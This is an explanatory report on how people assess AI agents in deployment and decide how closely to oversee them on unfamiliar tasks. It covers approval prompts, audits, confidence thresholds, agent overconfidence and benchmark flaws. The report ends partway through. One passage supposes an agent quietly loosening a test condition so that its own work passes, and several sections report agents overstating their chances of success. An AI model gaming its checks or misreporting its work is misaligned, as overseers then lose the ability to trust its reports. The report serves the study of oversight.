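# Assessing AI agents in real use and overseeing them on unfamiliar tasks

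## Agents, human oversight and what makes a task unfamiliar

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide how closely to watch it. A common policy is to let an agent work unsupervised on tasks where it has a good record and to supervise it closely on new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, endorses a version of this policy in which people can relax their approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

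For example, a developer at an online shop might ask an agent to update forty test files (small programs that check whether other code still works) after a colleague renamed some functions they refer to. The agent has done similar work many times. The developer types one instruction, goes to a meeting, and returns to find the files changed and every test passing. That afternoon, the developer asks the agent to change how the payment system handles partial refunds, in code the agent has never worked on. This time the developer reads the agent's plan before it starts, removes one step, requires the agent to ask before running each command, and keeps its log open. Twenty minutes later, the agent is about to run the new refund code against the live payment service instead of the test copy, and the developer stops it.

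There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, acknowledges this and defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Bengio and colleagues also require the system to plan its own way to a complex goal. The developer's agent meets both definitions. It acts through tool calls, each of which is a request from the model to the software around it to do one thing, such as open a file or run a command. The morning's chore might take a hundred tool calls. Deployment means using an agent for real work, where its mistakes can affect real systems and people, rather than on test problems.

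*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the research on agents, describes an agent system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that feeds the model its instructions and manages its tools, memory and permissions. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates the job. The notation is only a reminder of these parts, but it is useful because changing the commands that the harness offers can change the results even when the model stays the same. A good record therefore belongs to the whole system. If the agent works on another company's code or gets different tools, some of its record no longer applies. An established task is therefore a kind of task on which the agent has a checked record in the same setting. Forty mornings without apparent problems would not make a task established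 if nobody had opened the test files.

Oversight is everything people do to limit, follow, check, correct or stop an agent's work, before, during and after it. Some specialists define it more narrowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for deliberate monitoring and intervention by people whom an organisation has appointed and trained for the role. By that definition, the developer was arguably not overseeing anything, even in the afternoon, since nobody had made it part of the job. The wider definition suits agents better, because the person who uses an agent is usually also the person who oversees it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) focuses on this double role. The narrower account is still right that, to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it, as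 the developer had when catching the refund code.

### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

Calling the refund job unfamiliar leaves open to whom, and what can go wrong depends on the answer.

A task can be new to the agent, meaning unlike the work on which its makers trained and tested it, but familiar to the agent's supervisor or to the organisation using it. Suppose an insurer's pension system is written in a programming language that its own staff invented in the 1980s and nobody else uses. No model has been trained on much code in this language, but the supervising engineer has maintained the system for twenty years and can spot a wrong line at a glance. If the insurer has used the agent on this code for a year and counted its errors, it also knows roughly how often the agent fails there, even though the language is still unlike what the model was trained on.

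A task is new to the supervisor when they cannot judge the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. Public code in Go is plentiful, so the work was presumably ordinary for the agent. The developer had read every line but could report only that the lines "looked legit". More attention would not have helped much, because the developer had little to judge the code by.

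A task can also be new to the organisation, meaning that there is no record of how the agent performs on it there. Suppose a firm buys an agent to sort supplier invoices. The agent's makers have tested it on thousands of invoices, and the accountant who will supervise it has handled invoices for decades, but nobody has run this agent on this firm's invoices and counted the mistakes. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a practitioner's proposal for teams that mix people and AI, has not yet been field-tested. It argues that what a team can safely delegate depends on the system's ability, the risk of the task, the organisation's circumstances and whether qualified reviewers are available. The makers' test scores cover only the system's ability. Of the three kinds of newness, a missing record is the easiest to fix, because the firm can create one by running the agent, checking all its work for a while and writing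 down the results.

The organisation has certainly not given the agent the refund job before. The job is probably not very new to the agent, since much payment code is similar. Whether it is new to the supervising developer depends on how well they know the payment system, which the story left out. If they wrote it, an afternoon of close watching is worth a lot, and "watch it more closely when the task is new" is good advice. If they inherited it last week, they may spend the afternoon watching, get tired and still miss a refund bug. The advice is then of little use, and it would be better to find a colleague who knows the code.

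### New, hard, risky, and hard to check

A new task is not necessarily difficult, dangerous or impossible to check, but the refund job is a little of each, which makes these properties easy to confuse. Research on delegation separates them. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) treated a task's difficulty, its risk and a person's trust in the AI as separate factors in what people want to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including complexity, criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility. Novelty is not on the list. The nearest characteristic is uncertainty, which covers ambiguity about the surroundings, the inputs and the chance of success. The omission is defensible because familiarity is a relation between a task and whoever faces it. It can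 change while the task stays the same, for example when a supervisor leaves or the company switches models.

A task's difficulty is separate from its newness to the agent. Changing the wording on a button is easy, even in a program the agent has never opened. Tracking down memory errors in a large database is hard, but an agent may have done it two hundred times in the same company, with an engineer confirming each result.

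A task's stakes are separate from its familiarity, but the two are easy to confuse because so much official advice sorts tasks by stakes. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before they widen an agent's autonomy. Singapore's government framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, requires human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and actions that cross boundaries the user has defined. A low-stakes, reversible, normal-looking step in a job that the agent has never done before would meet none of these conditions unless the user had set a boundary there.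 Plenty of high-stakes work is also familiar. A monthly payroll run is routine, for example, but an error in it can affect everyone who is paid.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes between an agent asking a person to approve a consequential action and asking them to resolve an ambiguity. In the second case, the danger is mostly that the agent spends a long time on the wrong thing. Unfamiliar tasks are likely to lead to this second kind of request even when little is at stake.

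A dependable check is a test that shows reliably, and with little effort, whether the work is right. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Where such a check exists, it hardly matters whether the task is new. If the checker accepts the proof and the statement is the one they wanted, nobody needs the agent's record in that branch of mathematics. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks of this kind can be delegated without trusting whoever does the work. Other tasks are harder to check. Zhu and Cai point to database fields and test results as evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account, and contrast them with goals such as making a document accurate, which no single test can settle. Even a familiar task may lack a dependable check, such as a market summary that an agent has drafted every month for years.

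The morning's chore is hard to place on this scale because the agent was editing the tests that seemed to provide a dependable check on its work. If it had loosened a condition in one of them to get rid of an error, that test would have passed too. The developer was therefore relying on the agent's record, but may well have believed the tests were the check.

### Where a person can step in

Most of the points at which people can act come from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found developers working before, during and after an agent's run. Approval prompts, which many agent products build in, should be treated separately.

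- Limits set beforehand restrict what the agent can reach or do at all, for instance by confining it to a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer with no route to live systems.
- A jointly made plan settles the approach before the work begins, while a change of direction is still cheap.
- An approval prompt asks a person to allow one action before the agent takes it.
- Live monitoring means following the agent while it works, with the power to interrupt it.
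- After-the-fact review means checking the agent's output, or the record of its actions, once it has finished.

In the afternoon, the developer used a plan, approval prompts and live monitoring, and the monitoring caught the problem. A limit that blocked the agent's access to the live payment service would have been better, because it would have prevented the problem.

Each position also has its own weakness. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Review at the end comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked through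 many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. One response is automatic approval, which lets actions proceed under a standing rule or on another model's decision, without asking a person. Automatic approval usually needs some form of escalation, a way to pass doubtful cases back to a person.

### Two open questions

In the morning, the developer was confident in the agent because it had succeeded repeatedly on one kind of task in one company's code, though nobody had inspected some of those successes. Tests before deployment can also give confidence, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it is difficult to predict an agent's behaviour in operation from tests alone. Neither the past successes nor the tests seem to provide much evidence of how reliably the agent would handle refunds.

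It is also unclear whether people watch agents more closely on unfamiliar tasks, and whether doing so helps. In Anthropic's early analysis of traffic from customers who build on its models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, but only 67% did on highly complex ones. These figures cannot show what people do when the work is new, because they sort tasks by complexity, and a complex task may be one that its user has delegated many times. Bengio and colleagues list when and how oversight changes in real use among the priorities for further research.

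Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe, which is a reasonable standard for judging whether watching helps. Time spent watching does not count towards it. The developer who read every line of Go watched closely, but it is hard to say whether that made any harm less likely.

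## What past success can show about a new task

Suppose someone at the online shop had checked 300 of the agent's test-file updates and found no mistakes. The observed failure rate would be zero, but an agent that fails on average once in every 200 tasks would still have about a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. This record is therefore not enough to tell such an agent from a perfect one. A clean record is useful mainly for ruling out high failure rates.

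### What a clean record rules out

If the agent fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent (the outcome of one doesn't affect the others), the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce n straight successes less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

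*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, the rule of three, to surgeons who report long series of operations without a death or complication. It advises using the formula only for more than 30 cases, because it is too rough below that. After ten tasks without a failure, for example, the formula gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

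*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when agents may act unattended, also gives a best guess, rather than a bound, for the chance that an agent with ten clean runs fails on the eleventh. If every failure rate was equally likely before the runs, the chance is one in twelve, or about 8%.

Rare failures take long records to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts. The model would have a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt safety test with no harmful output, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 tasks if it succeeds at all of them, but 473 if it fails one.

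Even a low failure rate makes a failure likely over enough tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each task, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The shop's 300 clean updates might justify letting the agent make the next update unsupervised, but they are weak grounds for doing the same with the next thousand.

### When the record stops applying

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, that the next task is of the same kind, and that the agent has not changed. Real records often violate all three assumptions.

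Updating forty test files for the same renamed function is close to a single task, because an agent that understands the change will probably get them all right. If the 300 updates came in thirty batches of ten near-identical files, the record is worth little more than 30 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 10% than 1%. The choice of tasks matters too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes can come from a faulty test procedure that never produces the inputs on which the system fails. Much the same can happen when a developer gives the agent only the jobs that look easy.

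The refund job is a case of distribution shift, meaning the agent's new work differs from the work that produced its record. Three hundred clean test-file updates put no statistical limit on how often the agent gets refunds wrong. The developer may still have good reasons to expect success, such as the agent's work on similar code elsewhere, but a longer record on test files would not strengthen those reasons.

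It is also hard to tell from the outside which tasks are alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, some models did noticeably worse. They also ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs.

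A model update can make an agent's past record a less reliable guide to its performance, even if its users have changed nothing. Safety engineers face a similar problem when they want to reuse a component with a good service history in a new setting. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that the two strictest safety levels require a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Few users of a hosted model could meet the last condition, because they do not see what its provider changes.

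Throwing the record away after every change is sometimes less cautious than keeping it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), drawing on work by Littlewood and Wright from 1997, discusses a program that is repaired after failing during testing. In that case, it is more conservative to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Suppose the shop wants to show a failure rate below 1% and the agent fails on its twentieth task. After the repair, the agent would need 453 clean tasks if the shop kept the earlier results, compared with 299 if it started again.

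### Averages and unchecked work

An agent can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose 90% of the shop's tasks are established and fail 1% of the time, and the other 10% are unfamiliar and fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, or 2.9%. In a month with 1,000 tasks, 29 would fail, and 20 of those would come from the 100 unfamiliar ones. A manager who sees only the overall rate might reasonably decide to give the agent more unfamiliar tasks. If those grew to half of the total, the overall rate would rise to 10.5%, even though the agent had not become worse at either kind of task.

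More data does not help with this, because ten thousand tasks in the same mix would only make the 2.9% figure more precise. The shop has to count each kind of task separately, which is difficult if people check only some of them.

Suppose the shop's developers review all the unfamiliar work, catch 60% of its failures, and leave established tasks unchecked. Of the month's 29 failures, they find 12, all on unfamiliar tasks. Unless customers complain, the other 17 go uncounted, including all nine on established tasks. The shop's log now shows 900 established tasks with no known failures. Applying the rule of three to it would give an upper bound of 0.33% on their failure rate, a third of the true rate. If a model update then raised the true rate to 5%, the log would look the same. Checking only unfamiliar work therefore leaves the developers without evidence that established tasks are still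 safe to leave unchecked.

Past success can also mislead when a person has checked the work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* examines a scheme in which an agent may act alone once a person has approved enough of its runs. If the reviewer rejected the bad runs, a clean record is, in the paper's words, "evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent". It measures how often the agent and reviewer both fail, but the operator needs to know how often the agent will fail without the reviewer. The operator should therefore log the agent's output before anyone corrects it.

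The shop can correct for selective checking by choosing established tasks at random, regardless of how they look, and checking them properly. The number it needs to check depends on the failure rate it wants to detect. If the rate had risen to 5%, a perfect auditor would need 59 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. An auditor who catches only 60% of failures would find them in 3% of tasks and would need to check 99, about a ninth of the shop's 900 established tasks in a month. The sample should cover different days and batches, since 99 files from one renaming would again not be independent.

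### When review pays

Whether to review a particular task is a question of cost. Let p be the chance that the agent fails, L the loss if a failure gets through, d the chance that review catches it, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the shop pays c every time and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

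p × d × L > c.

The table applies this to a review that costs $10. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| Task | p | d | L | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1% | 60% | $500 | $3 |
| New to the agent | 20% | 60% | $500 | $60 |
| New to the agent and its supervisor | 20% | 10% | $500 | $10 |
| Established, with high stakes | 1% | 60% | $50,000 | $300 |

Reviewing the established task would cost the shop $10 and save it $3. When the task is new only to the agent, review is worth six times its cost. If the supervisor cannot judge the work either, the value of review falls to $10, which just covers its cost.

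In the formula, p tends to be higher when a task is new to the agent, and d is lower when it is new to the supervisor. When a task is new to the organisation, nobody there knows p. For the task in the third row, a review by a colleague who caught 60% of failures would be worth $60 instead of $10.

The formula leaves out reviewers' false alarms, which hold up work that was fine. The derivation also assumes that a caught failure does no harm, which is wrong if the agent has already sent the money. For irreversible steps, d should count only the failures that a person catches in time.

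A best estimate of p seems more suitable here than a cautious upper bound, since L already accounts for how bad a failure would be. After 60 clean tasks, the upper bound is 4.9%, which makes a review with d = 0.6 and L = $500 worth about $15. The calculation that gave one in twelve after ten clean runs now gives one in 62, or 1.6%, which makes the same review worth about $5. The two figures lead to opposite decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can be counterproductive in decisions of this kind, and recommends an estimate that uses all the available information. For the refund job, the developer would have to estimate p from similar work, from tests and from how hard the code looks.

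People seldom measure d. *READY or Not* (2026) assesses business agents that handle the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to a person. It calculates a statistical lower bound on the agent's success rate for the cases it keeps, but assumes a success rate for human review. If the assumed rate is too high, the estimate for the agent and reviewer combined will be too high as well.

Random audits fail the test in the table, since each costs $10 and saves an expected $3. The 99 audits would cost $990 and save about $300. For the remaining $690, the shop gets a good chance of noticing if p has changed. A rise from 1% to 5% on 900 unreviewed tasks would cost it an extra $18,000 a month, so the audits are probably worth the money.

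### Letting the system decide when to hand over

A person cannot work through this calculation for every step an agent takes, so it would help if the agent could determine when to hand over to a person. Some deployed agents already pause for human input. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the theory behind this to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives an answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of threshold for agents. In the notation above, an agent should hand over when its confidence falls below 1 − c/L.

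If a review costs $10 and a failure costs $500, the threshold is 98%. This is the review rule with d = 1, because it assumes that the person always gets the right answer. If the person catches 60% of failures, the threshold drops to about 97%, and if they catch 10%, it drops to 80%. An agent should therefore ask for help less often when the person is less likely to catch its failures.

The agent only needs to estimate its probability of success well enough to know which side of the threshold it is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But with a threshold of 98%, the agent has to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. By the rule of three, that takes hundreds of checked tasks of the same kind, and the agent has none when the task is unfamiliar.

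In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The two standard measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and a system that never answers makes no mistakes but is useless. Developers usually set the threshold by calibrating the confidence scores, which means adjusting them on checked examples until, for instance, answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

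In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested how well a filter for a mid-sized language model's answers works when the questions change. They calibrated the filter on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and released only answers with more than 65% confidence. On new TriviaQA questions, the filter released 40% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it released 21%, and 63% of those were wrong, although a working filter should have kept errors below 35%. The automatic grading rejected some correct answers in both sets, so the true error rates are probably lower. A second model, which they trained to pick out good answers, did better, with 16% wrong on TriviaQA and 46% on NQ-Open. Even so, answering nothing on NQ-Open would have scored higher under their scoring, which penalised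 mistakes.

Calibration fails in this way because it records how often the model was right at each level of confidence on past examples. On different questions, the same confidence can go with a different success rate, and the confidence score does not show the change. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, notes that keeping the share of rejected cases steady under such shifts is also hard. A team whose agent starts on new work may therefore get far more or far fewer requests for help than it planned for.

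Learning to defer also takes the person into account. As *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes it, the system learns to do the task while also learning which cases to pass to an outside expert. It can then keep a difficult case if the expert would do even worse, so it is in effect estimating both p and d. But it has to learn from cases where someone knows how well both the system and the expert did, which don't exist for a new kind of task. The paper's own system keeps a running estimate, also based on past tasks, of whether it will succeed, and uses it after each step to decide whether to continue or hand over to a stronger model.

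Another approach is to detect unusual inputs directly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the right answer is unclear, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Many classifiers learn only where the boundary between categories lies, not how common an input is, so they can be very confident about something they have never encountered. A separate novelty detector can help, but someone has to set its threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that if the detector does not score new inputs as more unusual than all its training data, any threshold will either reject nothing or reject some of the familiar data.

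Even a good novelty detector measures only how unusual an input is, not whether the system will get it wrong. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) argues that refusing every unusual question is too conservative, because models answer a fair share of them correctly. Accepting every ordinary-looking task can also be a mistake. A detector might rate the shop's refund job as quite ordinary, even though the agent nearly ran its code against the live payment service.

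*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method closer to a random audit. An organisation runs the system on pilot tasks with randomly assigned thresholds for releasing answers, and experts check the answers that would be released under each threshold. The organisation then chooses the threshold that automates the most work while keeping errors among released answers below a limit. The method also sets a maximum chance that the chosen threshold breaks this limit. This is a sound way to set a threshold for work like the pilot tasks, but the guarantee does not extend to other work.

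### How well agents predict their own failures

All these methods would work better if agents could reliably predict when they would fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three of the leading models of late 2025 to estimate their chances of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro that reviewed finished solutions gave them an average 77% chance of being correct, but only 22% were. The other two models were also far too optimistic. When the researchers asked the reviewing agent to look for bugs, the share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%.

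Overconfidence seems to get worse as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two benchmarks, they overestimated it by 13 to 38 percentage points. On the harder one, their predictions fell by less than their success did, and the gaps grew to 15 to 41 points. If unfamiliar tasks tend to be harder for an agent, it will overestimate its success most on those tasks, where its supervisor most needs an accurate prediction.

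If an agent is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, a supervisor can subtract the excess. A more serious problem is an agent that gives the same confidence to its successes and its failures, because then no threshold can separate them. Rabanser and colleagues measured both problems in models released up to mid-2026. Average confidence matched success rates much better in newer models than in older ones. Newer models were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the more open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

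Models seem to go wrong in estimating p, their chance of success, more than in acting on the estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts they could not complete. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking a person. When the prompt stated how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision absent from its training. Without that figure, it made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. An agent on an unfamiliar task also has to supply its own estimate.

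Training an agent on outcomes may improve its estimate of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent in a text-based household game for stating confidence that matched whether it went on to succeed. The agent became better at recognising from its first step which tasks it would fail. It did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although there were some early signs of this in a second game. The first ability is more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over. But the test tasks came from the same game as the training tasks, so the result does not show that an agent would predict its failures on a new kind of work.

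A separate program can also make the prediction from a record of the agent's steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports that such a predictor can transfer to other settings. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a similar predictor on coding agents that were not in its training data. The predictor remained reliable for most of them, but it overstated GPT-5-mini's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. None of Cao's changes to the training data removed these errors. A firm would have to check a sample of its own agent's work to find out whether the predictor's estimates are wrong for that agent.

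## Test results compared with results in real work

A firm that has just bought an agent has not yet checked a sample of the agent's work, so it usually starts from published test scores. Most of these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of grading the answers. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists as an open question how well evaluations before deployment predict what happens afterward. Software development is a good place to look for an answer because it has well-known benchmarks and developers' work leaves detailed records.

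### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that most leading developers then used to report progress. Each task is based on a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

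In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was that the tests required details the task description didn't specify. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features that the description had not asked for.

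The 59.4% error rate applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because they were hard for o3. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The other flaw was contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

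Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so the two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. Contamination is the more serious problem for someone deciding how closely to watch an agent, because a model that has trained on the benchmark tasks will not have trained on a company's private code. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

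### Asking maintainers to judge the patches

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would not have accepted about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

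That figure is already adjusted for strict reviewers. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones with this correction, and 35 points below without it.

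The correction is fair if the maintainers' disagreements and changing standards affect human and AI patches in the same proportion. The agents had only one attempt, whereas most human developers revise their work after feedback. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of producing mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact proportion is out of date.

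The reasons for rejection matter more to a supervisor than the number of rejections. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which mostly takes up people's time later. Others passed every test but did not solve the problem or broke other code, so a supervisor who relied on the tests would have accepted them.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where a good patch had failed. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The results probably differ because OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure.

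Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around maintainers' judgement. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that the developers wrote the grading criteria in advance, covering correctness, the quality of the agent's own tests, style and whether the change stays within scope. Some criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails one scores zero. Version 2.0 puts more weight on requirements the prompt leaves unstated. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

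Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in the October 2026 results, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are weighted averages over the criteria, so 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third of eight on the previous version of the test, with 50.0%, to sixth on the new one, with 23.9%.

A vendor has an interest in which tasks and criteria count, though in this case the new version made the vendor's own model look worse. Outsiders have had little information for judging the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI rates the previous version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1* and rates the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

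### Felt speed and measured speed

Maintainers' judgements show whether a patch is acceptable, but not whether using an agent saves time once someone has prompted it, waited for it and corrected its work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tried to measure this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

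The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken 119 minutes and believed they had taken 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general.

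The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its results are dated, but two details still bear on oversight. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with. The second finding is only tentative, because the trial had too little data to be confident about any one of the 21 possible explanations it examined. If it holds, AI saves the most time on work that is new to the person supervising it, where that person is least likely to spot a mistake.

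METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

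The choice of which tasks to submit to a trial can hide a large time saving from AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take twenty hours each without it and two hours each with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no saving. Random assignment allows a fair comparison for the tasks in the trial, but it provides no information about the tasks left out.

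The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than it estimated.

Methods in which everyone can keep using AI avoid this problem, but they don't directly compare work with and without it. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. They are likely to be too high, partly because people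 give agents jobs they would never have spent a day on themselves.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

### Different outcomes give different answers

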